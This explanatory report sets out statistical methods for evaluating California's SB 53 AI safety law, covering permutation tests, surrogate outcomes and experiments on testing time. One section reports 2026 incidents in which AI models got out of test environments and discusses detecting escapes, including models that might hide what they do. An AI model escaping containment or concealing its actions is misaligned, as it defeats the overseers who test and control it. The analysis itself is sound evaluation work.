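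An evaluator could instead compare a company with its own past and ask whether the change after the law was unusual. This requires a long record, but companies only began publishing safety policies in September 2023, which leaves nine full quarters before SB 53 took effect. Even if the first quarter under the law were the most unusual of the ten, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the law had no effect) would be 1/10, above the 5% threshold researchers commonly use. The method also assumes that chance fluctuations follow the same pattern over time, which is doubtful for practices that were changing so quickly.

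### Permutation tests with eight companies

A permutation test needs no formula for the margin of error. The evaluator calculates the difference between covered and uncovered companies, then reassigns the "covered" and "uncovered" labels in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. If the law had no effect on any company, the difference under the real labels should not be unusually large compared with the others. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

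In an invented example, a law covers five of eight companies, and an evaluator records the change in each company's share of releases that had early outside testing. The share rises by 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percentage points at the covered companies, an average of 20, and by 12, 5 and 1 points at the uncovered ones, an average of 6. The difference between the averages is 14 points. Three of the eight companies can be labelled uncovered in 56 ways. Only two of these give a difference of 14 points or more, the real labelling and the one that swaps the companies that rose by 12 and 10, so the p-value is 2/56, or 3.6%.

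The smallest possible p-value depends on how many companies the law leaves out:

| Uncovered companies out of eight | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| 2 | 28 | 1/28 (3.6%) |
| 3 | 56 | 1/56 (1.8%) |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 (1.4%) |

If only one of eight companies is uncovered, the test's p-value cannot be lower than 1/8, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level however large the law's effect.

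More labellings are possible when companies come under the law at different times. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating state policies, keeps the numbers of early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters fixed when it reassigns the labels. If four of the eight companies came under SB 53 in 2026, two in 2027 and two never, there would be 420 labellings instead of 28. The study also smooths the distribution of results when there are few labellings, so that the size of each difference counts as well as its rank. An evaluator could do the same, but should also report the unsmoothed p-value, because smoothing doesn't increase the number of companies in the comparison.

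Permutation tests can also be unreliable when one group is much more variable than the other. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, adjusts the test to work well in this case with at least four treated groups and a similar number of untreated ones. An evaluator with eight companies would need a nearly even split to meet that condition.

### Coverage depends on size

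A permutation test is usually interpreted as assuming that every way of dividing developers into covered and uncovered could have happened. This is reasonable if a lottery decides who gets a treatment. But SB 53's full set of duties depends on a company's revenue and computing power, so chance could not have left Google DeepMind out and brought a small start-up in.

A p-value of 1/56 therefore means that a difference this large would be rare if the law had no effect and the covered companies had been chosen at random. They weren't, so a low p-value may only reflect the difference between large and small developers. Large developers have more business customers asking for outside testing and attract more attention from journalists, so their practices might have improved faster than small developers' even without SB 53.

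*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for researchers, also finds that permutation tests perform poorly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than average. Alvarez and colleagues discuss a possible fix, which is to use only labellings that keep the same size imbalance between the groups. But if the law covers exactly the largest companies, only the real labelling meets that condition, so the p-value is always 1.

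Comparing companies just above a threshold with those just below it may not work well when a law covers only a few developers. There may be no companies close to the threshold, and some of those just below it may be there on purpose. Brookings reports a concern that companies will limit their computing power or restructure to avoid coverage. A company that does this has changed its behaviour because of the law, so researchers can't use it to estimate what would have happened without the law.

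A permutation test examines the hypothesis that the law made no difference to any company, but the legislature probably wants to know the average effect. If a law improved practices at some companies and worsened them equally at others, the average effect would be zero, but the test might still reject its hypothesis. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) mentions this as a drawback of permutation tests, along with their stronger assumptions about who receives the treatment.

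### Comparing required and unrequired practices

An evaluator can compare the practices a law requires with those it doesn't within each covered company, instead of comparing large companies with small ones. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but does not require them to give outside testers a minimum amount of time or to publish the size of their safety teams. If the law has an effect, the required practices should improve more than the others.

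In an invented case with eight covered companies, average compliance with required practices rises from 40% to 70%, while companies' use of unrequired practices rises from 35% to 50%:

(70 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 15 percentage points

Company-wide events should affect both kinds of practice, so the subtraction removes much of their influence. A new chief executive who cares about safety might raise both by 10 points, leaving the difference at 15. The comparison also works when every company is covered, because each one provides its own baseline.

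The estimate equals the regime effect if required and unrequired practices would have improved equally without the law, and if the law did not affect the unrequired ones. The evaluator can make the first assumption more plausible by pairing similar practices, such as two kinds of disclosure, and can check whether the members of each pair moved together before 2026. It is best to choose the pairs before collecting the results. Companies may have started preparing while SB 53 was still a bill, so a baseline from before 2025 is preferable where records exist.

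The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as both American and European legal deadlines approached. Comparing these frameworks with a practice that none of the laws requires would estimate the laws' combined effect. To isolate the effect of SB 53, the evaluator would need a practice that SB 53 requires and the other laws do not.

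Companies that already followed a required practice also have less room to improve. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the largest companies already claimed to do. For instance, a yes-or-no indicator for having a framework would show no change at Anthropic, because its voluntary policy predates the law. An indicator that measures the framework's contents would be more likely to detect a change.

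Suppose the 15-point average comes from differences of 30, 25, 20, 15, 15, 10, 5 and 0 points at the eight companies. The evaluator can apply a sign-change test. If there were no effect and chance were as likely to favour one kind of practice as the other, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. There are 256 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the eight numbers. Only two give an average of 15 or more, one with all plus signs and one with a minus sign on the zero alone, so the one-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.8%. With five companies, it could be no smaller than 1/32, or about 3%.

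The test assumes that the companies' results are independent, which may be untrue if they copy one another or react to the same event. It also cannot distinguish the effect of SB 53 from a trend that favoured required practices everywhere. If customers had already begun to demand risk summaries but cared little about the size of safety teams, all eight differences could be positive even without SB 53.

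An evaluator who also has data on uncovered companies can make the same comparison for them. In an invented continuation of the example, the practices that SB 53 requires of covered companies rise from 30% to 45% at uncovered companies, while other practices rise from 30% to 40%. The former rise 5 points more even though the law does not require them at these companies. Subtracting those 5 points from the 15-point difference at covered companies leaves an estimated effect of 10 points. This method, called a triple difference, allows for the two kinds of practice to have changed by different amounts without the law, as long as that difference would have been the same in both groups of companies.

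### Spillovers between practices

A spillover occurs when the law changes the practices that the evaluator uses for comparison. If drift is equal for both kinds of practice, then:

measured difference = effect on required practices − effect on unrequired practices

A company might hire more safety staff to write the required reports, and those staff might also organise longer testing windows. Suppose that, in the invented case, required and unrequired practices would both have risen by 8 points without the law. The law then raised required practices by 22 points and unrequired ones by 7. The evaluator still finds a difference of 15 points, which understates the 22-point effect on required practices.

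The comparison can also overstate the law's effect. Suppose that both kinds of practice would have risen by 20 points without the law, but the company responded to it by moving staff from voluntary testing to compulsory paperwork. The law added 10 points to the rise in required practices and took 5 points off the rise in unrequired ones. The difference between the two rises is again 15 points, but the effect on required practices was only 10. The results are identical in the two cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as staff records or interviews, to tell them apart.

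Both kinds of spillover have appeared in other fields. In *Three's a crowd*, De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026) studied tax credits for firms in selected industries in a special economic zone around ports in Campania, Italy. They estimate that employment rose by 6.8% at eligible firms and 3.8% in ineligible industries. A conventional triple difference underestimated the effect because it subtracted part of the benefit along with the drift.

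A scheme that paid British family doctors for meeting certain quality targets may be evidence of the opposite problem. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a review of studies, found no strong evidence that the scheme affected other care after one year, but some evidence of small declines after three, perhaps because doctors had shifted their attention. An evaluator who checked for such a shift only in the first year of SB 53 could miss it. The review also found smaller improvements where performance was already high before the payments began.

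De Nicolò and colleagues propose a model that estimates the effect and the spillover separately. One of its assumptions is that spillovers stay within the treated group, so for SB 53 the uncovered companies would have to be unaffected. That may not hold, because Brookings suggests that start-ups may adopt the law's practices voluntarily as customers and investors come to expect them.

### Negative-control outcomes

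A negative-control outcome is an outcome that the law should not affect but the suspected source of bias would. If it changes, the evaluator has reason to doubt the main estimate. One candidate for SB 53 is whether companies disclose the energy used in training, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. If a general move towards openness explains the rise in published risk assessments, energy disclosures should rise too.

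*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for health researchers, recommends listing the likely causes of bias and stating the expected direction before the analysis. For SB 53, the evaluator might write in 2026 that pressure for openness would increase energy disclosures and make the law look more effective than it is. Without such a prediction, the evaluator could easily explain away an awkward result.

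A reassuring result can also be misleading, because opposing biases can cancel out, according to *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's weaknesses. For example, customers might push companies to disclose more about energy while competition pushes them to disclose less, leaving the total unchanged. If competition had no such influence on risk assessments, the main estimate would still be too high.

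SB 53 may also lead companies to disclose tests they were already running, which would look like an improvement. Medical researchers call a similar problem detection bias. To check for it, the evaluator could compare how much testing from 2024 appears in documents published before the law with how much appears in later ones. The law cannot have changed how much testing happened in 2024, so any increase must come from better records. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* cautions that this kind of inference is safe only if detection is the main suspected source of bias.

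### Reporting an uncertain result

An evaluator should begin with each company's result, using anonymous labels if necessary, because an average of eight companies can hide large differences between them. It also helps to recalculate the average with each company left out in turn. In the invented case with a 15-point average, leaving out the company with the largest difference gives 12.9 points and leaving out the one with the smallest gives 17.1, so no single company is responsible for the result.

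Alongside any p-value, the evaluator should state the smallest one the test could have produced. Otherwise, the legislature may take a p-value of 1/8 as evidence that SB 53 failed, when the test could not have produced a lower one. Alvarez and colleagues recommend favouring methods whose assumptions are most believable in the case at hand. If several methods seem reasonable, an evaluator can report all their p-values and use the largest as a cautious summary. But if one of those methods can never produce a p-value below 1/8, this summary will make every result look inconclusive.

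The most useful addition is to calculate how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* suggests this sensitivity analysis when there are few groups and no believable way to treat them as alike. Suppose that in the two years before SB 53, required practices had already gained 4 points on unrequired ones. At that pace, they would have gained another 6 points in the three years after it, so the law would account for 9 of the 15 points. The existing trend could explain all 15 only if its pace had risen from 2 points a year to 5.

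The evaluator could then tell the legislature that required practices improved by 15 points more than the others, and that SB 53 accounts for about 9 of those points if the earlier trend continued. The evaluator should add that the effect on required practices would be larger than 9 points if SB 53 also improved unrequired practices, and smaller if companies neglected unrequired practices in order to comply.

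## Checking whether better practices produce safer models

If an evaluator shows that SB 53 made companies test more, the legislature will still want to know whether the companies' models became safer. A company can give outside testers more time with a model and then ignore what they find. The evaluator therefore has to estimate both how much the law changed the practice and how much the practice changed the safety of the models.

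Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law adds 10 business days of outside testing to each release. To measure safety, the evaluator runs the same set of severe tests on every model on its release day, and records the share it fails as its serious-flaw rate. If each 10 days of outside testing lowers that rate by 4 percentage points, the law's effect on safety is the product of the two links:

10 days × (4 points ÷ 10 days) = 4 percentage points

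Splitting the effect helps because the evaluator can use different data for each link. Only the very few companies the law covers can show how many days of testing it added. But the evaluator can use any company's models to study how much 10 days of testing improves safety, and can even run an experiment. The split also shows where a law failed. If companies didn't test for longer, the legislature could write a stricter duty. If they did and their models were no safer, a stricter version of the same duty would probably add work without making models safer.

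The product is less certain than either link. If the law added 10 days, give or take 6, and each 10 days removes 4 points, give or take 3, the margin of error on the product is roughly:

4 × √((6/10)² + (3/4)²) ≈ 3.8 points

This formula assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Under that assumption, the law's effect on safety could be almost 8 points or close to zero.

### When the links can be multiplied

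Multiplying gives the law's whole effect only if the law affects safety through testing alone. SB 53 might also lead a company to hire more safety engineers, which could make its models safer even if outsiders never saw them. The 4 points would then be only the part of the effect that comes from testing.

The evaluator also has to know that testing causes the improvement. Managers who care about safety may both give testers more time and have models trained more carefully. Their models would then have fewer flaws than other companies' even if the testers found nothing, and an evaluator who simply compared the companies would credit testing with improvements that came from the training.

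Extra days of outside testing may help less than earlier ones, because testers are likely to find the easiest flaws first. An estimate based on companies that went from no outside testing to 10 days may therefore be of little use in predicting the effect at a company that goes from 20 days to 30.

Multiplying the average increase in testing by its average benefit can also mislead. In an invented case, company A adds 20 days of testing, but its models already have so few flaws that each 10 days lowers their flaw rate by only 1 point. Company B adds no days, although 10 days would lower its rate by 7 points. The average increase is 10 days and the average benefit is 4 points per 10 days, so the product is still 4 points. But A's rate falls by 2 points and B's doesn't fall at all, so the true average is 1 point. Where the data allow, multiplying within each company and then averaging the results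 is better.

Finally, estimates based on companies that volunteered days for testing predict the effect of a law only if legally required days are as effective. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reports on a Harvard conference where an environmental consultant said from experience that companies that set up a management system because they wanted to manage themselves well got better results than companies that did so under pressure. If AI testing works the same way, these estimates will exaggerate what a legal duty can achieve.

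### When a practice can stand in for safety

Testing time and the serious-flaw rate are both surrogate outcomes, which evaluators measure in place of a harm that is rare or slow to appear. SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, and with luck there will be none to count by 2028, with or without the law. Medical researchers similarly measure the thickness of an artery wall instead of waiting years for heart attacks.

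In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria for this. With a law as the treatment, testing time as the surrogate and model safety as the true outcome, they are:

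1. The law changes model safety.
2. The law changes testing time.
3. Model safety depends on testing time.
4. Among models with the same testing time, safety does not depend on whether the law was in force.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because the law's entire effect on safety has to come through testing time. An evaluator could check it by comparing models from before and after the law that were in the same capability tier and had 20 days of outside testing. If, to use invented numbers, they failed 12% of the severe tests in both periods, that would fit the criterion. If the rate fell to 9% after the law, something other than testing time made the models safer, perhaps another effect of the law or drift. With so few companies, the evaluator could easily miss a real difference.

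Prentice's criteria are more useful for ruling out a bad surrogate than for validating a good one. To show that the first criterion is met, an evaluator must already know that the law changed safety, which is usually what they hoped to learn from the surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Meeting all four doesn't prove causation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria don't account for common causes. At an AI developer, for example, careful managers might both test more and train models better.

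A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another. Testing time might be a reasonable surrogate for judging the EU's Code of Practice, which asks companies to give qualified evaluators enough access and resources. It would be a poor surrogate for judging a law that required only a set number of days of testing, because a company could comply by giving an unqualified tester a heavily restricted model for a month.

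### The surrogate paradox

A law can even improve the surrogate and make safety worse, although the two normally go together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm. The drug was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias, and people who had them were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

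The same thing could happen with AI testing. In this invented example, a law adds 10 days of outside testing at both companies, which lowers their serious-flaw rates by 4 points. But to prepare the testers' access and the paperwork, the companies take engineers away from building safeguards, which raises the rates by 7 points.

| Company (invented) | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
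| A | 20 days of testing, 10% serious-flaw rate | 30 days, 13% |
| B | 10 days of testing, 14% serious-flaw rate | 20 days, 17% |

Within each year, the company that tests for longer has safer models. Testing time rises at both companies, yet both companies' models become less safe by 3 points. Checking Prentice's fourth criterion would have revealed the problem, because 20 days of testing corresponded to a rate of 10% before the law and 17% after it.

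The paradox can occur even when no staff are diverted in this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A adds 30 days of testing and B cuts 10, so average testing time rises by 10 days. If each 10 days of testing lowers the rate by 1 point at A and 7 points at B, A's rate falls by 3 points and B's rises by 7. The average rate therefore rises by 2 points, making the models less safe on average, even though testing helps at both companies.

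An evaluator cannot rule out either case from records of testing time alone. Somebody has to test at least a sample of the models.

### Evidence from pollution-prevention laws

Other industries offer some evidence on whether management-based regulation makes products or workplaces safer. These laws require a company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, without telling it which technology to use or what result to reach. SB 53's requirement to write and follow a safety framework is an example. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that this approach suits AI better than fixed technical rules, and they cite studies that found less toxic pollution and less food poisoning after similar laws. They add that good results are never guaranteed.

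The pollution study, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), examined laws that 14 American states adopted during the 1990s. These laws required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. The other states had no such law, so Bennear compared changes at covered and uncovered plants, using yearly data on just over 31,000 plants.

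The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the laws than at similar plants elsewhere. Coglianese and Nash put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. The covered plants were also more likely to take steps to use or produce fewer toxic chemicals, known as source reduction.

Bennear's results fit both links, since the laws changed a practice and the outcome improved. But source reduction may not have caused the fall in releases, because plants could have cut them in other ways, such as by making less of a polluting product. *The impact of pollution prevention* examines the link from practice to outcome directly, by measuring how each plant's reported releases changed from the year before a source-reduction project to the year after. An evaluator of SB 53 could similarly compare a company's models from before and after it changed its testing.

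The evidence is encouraging for management-based laws in general, but Bennear's estimate is hard to apply to AI. She had thousands of plants on each side of the comparison, while SB 53 covers perhaps eight companies. Her plants also released toxic chemicals every year, so she could measure the outcome routinely, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. Even her outcome was partly a surrogate for harm, because a plant that switches to a smaller amount of a more poisonous chemical releases less by weight but may not do less harm.

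Another difficulty is that the plants reported their own releases, so a fall in the figures could mean less pollution or less reporting. Bennear therefore examined whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify them. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used legally required reports to study a voluntary programme because earlier research had found that companies' voluntary claims about greenhouse gases were biased in their own favour. SB 53's compulsory incident reports have a similar advantage over press releases, but they still need checking.

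### Management systems that exist only on paper

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. A factory that follows it sets its own goals, measures its progress and corrects problems, but the standard requires no particular level of environmental performance. AI safety frameworks share this weakness, since each company largely decides what its own framework requires.

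Coglianese and Nash describe several studies of such systems, whose results range from clear benefits to no effect. In one, Richard Andrews and his colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing sites. Some had adopted a formal environmental management system because a business customer required it, and the researchers compared these with sites that had neither the requirement nor a system. Managers at the sites with a required system reported greater improvements in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but no significant difference appeared in other areas. The managers were judging their own performance, so those who had spent money on a system had a reason to say it worked.

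Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency started with the metal-finishing industry in 1998. More than 300 firms joined and showed improvements over a 1992 baseline. But many of those improvements came before 1998, and Johnston concluded that the programme had a limited effect at best. An evaluator who compared 1992 with a later year would have missed this drift.

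After the agency set a goal for the whole of Boston's Charles River, the water became much cleaner. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued that a major reason was the more focused inspections and enforcement that the goal prompted. If California's attorney general inspects companies more closely because of SB 53, models could likewise become safer for reasons that have little to do with the frameworks.

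Companies may also meet a requirement formally without changing how they work. Some researchers at the Harvard conference expected this wherever a law changed neither managers' attitudes nor their incentives. One participant suggested that a management system might be a by-product of good management, with no effect of its own. If so, a law requiring every company to have one would not improve safety. But others thought that well-meaning managers may be unable to improve much without a formal system.

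The conference did not settle the question, and managers' attitudes are hard to measure because nearly every manager will claim to care. This is a reason for studies of SB 53 to pay particular attention to companies that changed a practice only when the law required it. If their models also became safer, managers' enthusiasm is a less likely explanation.

### The FDA's attempt to appraise companies

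In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began a pilot in which it would appraise a software developer's whole organisation and then give that developer's products a shorter review. The FDA faced a problem like that of AI regulators, because medical software changes much faster than the devices for which Congress wrote the law in 1976, and a developer may update it many times after release. The FDA describes the results in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

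The FDA planned to compare the new approach with its normal one. Staff would review a product as usual, then prepare a mock application containing the appraisal of the company and a shorter review of the product. If the mock application gave them enough information to judge the product safe and effective, the appraisal could replace some of the usual documents.

The FDA's pilot had nine participants, about as many companies as SB 53 covers. It stayed below ten because American law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more organisations for identical information. The FDA could also use only one legal route, the one for new types of device, so it had few products to study.

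The FDA did not set criteria for the appraisals in advance, because it didn't want to restrict the design too early, and the results were then not specific enough to support decisions about products. It collected 250 possible indicators and measurements, in categories such as complaints, defects and security, but found it hard to combine the participants' information into a repeatable method. Medium-length summaries were the least useful, since they raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a short statement that the company had passed or the full details.

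The FDA concluded that appraising the company would not be enough to replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Reviews of the individual product were particularly valuable when it was new or high-risk, and the most capable AI models are usually both.

The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 because its approach was impractical under existing law, not because well-run companies turned out to make dangerous software. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority. The FDA started from the premise that good processes lead to safe products, and with so few devices in the pilot, it had little chance to test that premise.

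The FDA learned more from data showing that a process worked over time than from reading a company's procedures alone, a finding directly useful to an evaluator of SB 53. The agency also found that some information about a company applied to many of its products, so appraising the company could shorten product reviews, though not replace them.

### Safety grades and the 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside systems during tests. These companies had the four highest grades of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The chance that four companies picked at random from the nine would be the top four is 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

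The companies differ in how many opportunities they have for an incident, so this pattern doesn't show that good practices make incidents more likely. A model can escape from a hacking test only if the company runs hacking tests and the model is good at hacking. OpenAI led the index's risk-assessment area partly because it ran a wider range of evaluations and worked with more outside testers. The experts found large gaps in xAI's evaluations, so its models may have fewer tests to escape from.

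A company that monitors its tests closely will also find more incidents, and an open company will disclose more of those it finds. The index rewards both habits. This invented example shows how far the public count can drift from the truth:

| Invented example | High-scoring company | Low-scoring company |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of runs in which the model gets out | 1% | 5% |
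| Actual escapes | 10 | 10 |
| Escapes the company notices | 8 | 2 |
| Escapes it discloses | 8 | 1 |

The high-scoring company has eight times as many public incidents, although its models escape only a fifth as often per run. If the low-scoring company detected no escapes or disclosed none, its public count would be zero.

The grades are also too broad for this comparison. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they also cover matters such as governance and transparency, so they do not certify how safely individual models perform. Whether a model gets out of a test depends more on how staff isolate and watch it. A company could therefore earn a good grade for its whistleblowing policy and public reports while running badly isolated tests.

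The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so that attack cannot have lowered OpenAI's grade. An evaluator could therefore treat the grade as a prediction and check it against later events. But one year of incidents at nine companies, with such uneven disclosure, is almost no evidence of whether better practices make models safer. The incidents also don't show that the practices are useless, because nobody knows how many more there would have been without them.

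For a fair comparison, the evaluator would have to ask every company for its number of test runs and have the same outsiders check a sample of the logs. Unannounced drills would help estimate how many escapes each company misses. If the high-scoring company in the table noticed 16 of 20 simulated escapes, the evaluator could estimate from its 8 known incidents that about 10 had occurred. This correction assumes that real escapes are as easy to notice as simulated ones, which they may not be if a model tries to hide what it is doing.

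### The case for measuring practices anyway

An evaluator who ignored practices and tested only models would still be relying on surrogates, and the tests may miss the rare failures that SB 53 is mainly meant to prevent. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, makes a similar point about offshore oil, where reducing common injuries on a rig may do little to reduce the risk of an explosion. Likewise, a developer could stop its chatbot from giving many mildly harmful answers without making a catastrophe any less likely.

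The National Academies suggest tracking near misses and other warning signs when catastrophes are too rare to show a law's effect. They caution that these signs may not be related closely enough to major accidents to serve as legal standards, though they can still help a regulator monitor its own rules. Records of practices are also useful when catastrophes are rare. If a company stops investigating its near misses, an evaluator has reason to worry even if no model has yet caused serious harm.

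Practices also produce much of the information about models. Coglianese and Nash explain that management rules can work by making companies look for risks they would otherwise not have paid to find. Managers may then act on what they learn, or outsiders may pressure them. Coglianese and Crum add that the harmful things an AI system can produce are often too numerous or too hard to define for a regulator to monitor from outside. An evaluator who tests only models has to guess what might go wrong, and may miss a danger that the company's records would have revealed.

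The main objection to measuring practices is that it rewards paperwork. If the legislature praises companies for long testing windows, they will lengthen the windows whether or not the testers find anything. The Future of Life Institute has itself warned that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

This objection is strong against scores for documents, but weaker against records of what a company did with its test results. Suppose outside testers find 12 serious flaws at each of two companies. The first company gives the testers 30 days and fixes 2 of the flaws before release, while the second gives them 15 days and fixes 11. The first looks better on testing time, but the second has done far more to make its model safe.

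Companies could also improve their results on this measure without making their models safer, for instance by calling inconvenient findings minor or by blocking only the exact request a tester used. The testers should therefore decide how serious each flaw is and test it again after the repair. This costs more, but a cheaper measure is of very little use if companies can satisfy it just by scheduling a longer testing period.

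### An experiment on testing time

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how much testing helps, because companies choose how long to test. A company that is worried about a model may give testers extra time. The most flawed models would then get the longest tests, and testing would appear to do harm. Comparing each company's models before and after it changed its usual testing time would reduce this problem but not remove it, since the company may have changed other things at the same time.

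A lottery would give a clearer answer. An evaluator and a group of willing companies could run it as follows:

1. Each company holds every release candidate for 20 business days before release.
2. A lottery within each company gives half of its candidates outside testing for the first 10 days and the other half for all 20.
3. The company's own staff go on testing and repairing all the candidates for the full 20 days.
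4. On release day, a separate team runs the same secret set of severe tests on each model, without knowing how long the outside testing lasted.
5. The evaluator compares the average serious-flaw rates of the two groups, matching models by company and capability tier.

Because the lottery takes place within companies, careful and careless managers contribute equally to both groups. Both groups also wait the same amount of time, so the comparison shows what the outsiders add to the company's own work. Since chance assigns the extra days, they are more like days required by law than days a company chose to give.

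The number of models needed depends on how much their rates vary. Suppose the true difference is 4 points, as in the invented case above, and rates within a company and tier have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 25 models in each group. Eight companies releasing six models each would supply 48 of these 50 models in one year. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the experiment would take about four years.

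The choice of outcome matters even more. Suppose the evaluator recorded only whether each model had any serious flaw, and the extra testing reduced the share of flawed models from 20% to 16%. To detect that reduction, the evaluator would need more than 1,400 models in each group, or about 60 years of releases.

Companies might refuse to join the experiment because it leaves the length of testing to chance, and those that joined might be unusually careful. Giving a very dangerous model the shorter test would also be hard to defend. The organisers could exclude such models, but the legislature would learn nothing about the models that worry it most. Alternatively, they could treat each company's normal testing time as the minimum and use the lottery only to add days.

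A safer experiment would use model copies that nobody plans to release. Developers could train hidden flaws into the copies, and the evaluator could record how many the testers have found after 10 days and after 20. This would show how quickly testers find flaws of a known kind, but the evaluator would still need repair records from real releases to see whether companies repair the flaws that testers find. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially in later and more capable models.

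## Applying results from retired models to their successors

A 2027 experiment on testing time would use that year's models, but the legislature will be deciding about their successors. The evaluator therefore has to judge whether the results hold for the newer models.

### Two different claims about a successor

"The results still hold" can mean that a successor is as safe as the model it replaced, or that the law affects the successor as much as it affected its predecessor. Either claim can be true without the other. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of severe tests that each model fails.

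| Invented example | Without the law | With the law | Regime effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired model | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Successor A | 50% | 42% | −8 points |
| Successor B | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

Successor A is far more dangerous than the retired model, but the law improves its safety just as much. Successor B is as safe as the retired model was under the law, but the law no longer makes it any safer, perhaps because its developer would have fixed the same flaws anyway to satisfy customers. Test results for B would reassure the public but wouldn't help the legislature decide whether to keep the law.

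Once a successor exists, anyone with access to it can check whether it is as safe as its predecessor. Checking whether the law had the same effect on the safety of both models is harder, because the evaluator has to estimate how safe each would have been without the law.

The meaning of "the same effect" also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the original rate. The law cut the retired model's failure rate from 20% to 12%, a drop of 8 points, or 40%. If the law also cut successor A's failure rate by 40%, that rate would fall from 50% to 30%, a drop of 20 points. The evaluator has to choose which measure to carry over, and the better choice is the one that has changed less between model generations.

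### The transport formula

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) starts with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York. New Yorkers are older on average, and the treatment's effect varies with age. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects, weighted by New York's age distribution.

An evaluator can do the same with types of model in place of age groups:

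effect among successors = sum over model types of (effect in that type × that type's share of the successors)

In symbols, with z standing for a model type:

τ\* = Σ τ(z) × p\*(z)

Here τ(z) is the regime effect that the evaluator measured in type z among the old models, p\*(z) is the share of the successors that belong to type z, and the star marks the new group. Pearl and Bareinboim write the formula for outcomes instead of effects:

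P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in the new group if treatment x is imposed on everyone. The formula for the law's effect is the average outcome with the law minus the average outcome without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing duty cuts the rate of serious flaws by 10 points in chat models and by 2 points in long-running agents, which are harder to test. If 80% of the models studied were chat models and 20% were agents, the average effect was:

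0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

If only 10% of the successors are chat models and 90% are agents, it becomes:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points

The duty works as well as before on each type, but its average effect falls by two thirds because developers now release mostly agents. An evaluator who repeated the old figure of 8.4 would tell the legislature to expect three times the likely benefit.

The formula gives the right answer under four conditions. The types must capture every difference between old and new models that changes the effect. The models studied must have included every type found among the successors. The legal duty must be the same in practice, and the outcome must be measured in the same way.

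### Sorting models by the right feature

An effect modifier is a feature of models or companies that changes the size of the regime effect. In the example, the modifier is how long a model works without supervision. The evaluator needs to measure only the differences between old and new models that change the effect.

A label can mislead if it only correlates with the trait that changes a treatment's effect. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no influence on the treatment but tends to rise with age. The researchers should apply the Los Angeles result unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages younger, and should not if New Yorkers' language skills differ because they are older. When nobody has recorded age, the two cases can produce identical data, so the choice depends on knowing why the cities differ.

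The word "agent" could mislead an evaluator in this way. Suppose companies start selling ordinary chat models as agents to attract customers. The share of models labelled agents rises from 20% to 90%, but the models work unsupervised for no longer than before. The true effect is still 8.4 points, but applying the formula to the labels gives 2.8. It would be safer to sort the models by a measured quantity, such as the median number of hours they run between human checks.

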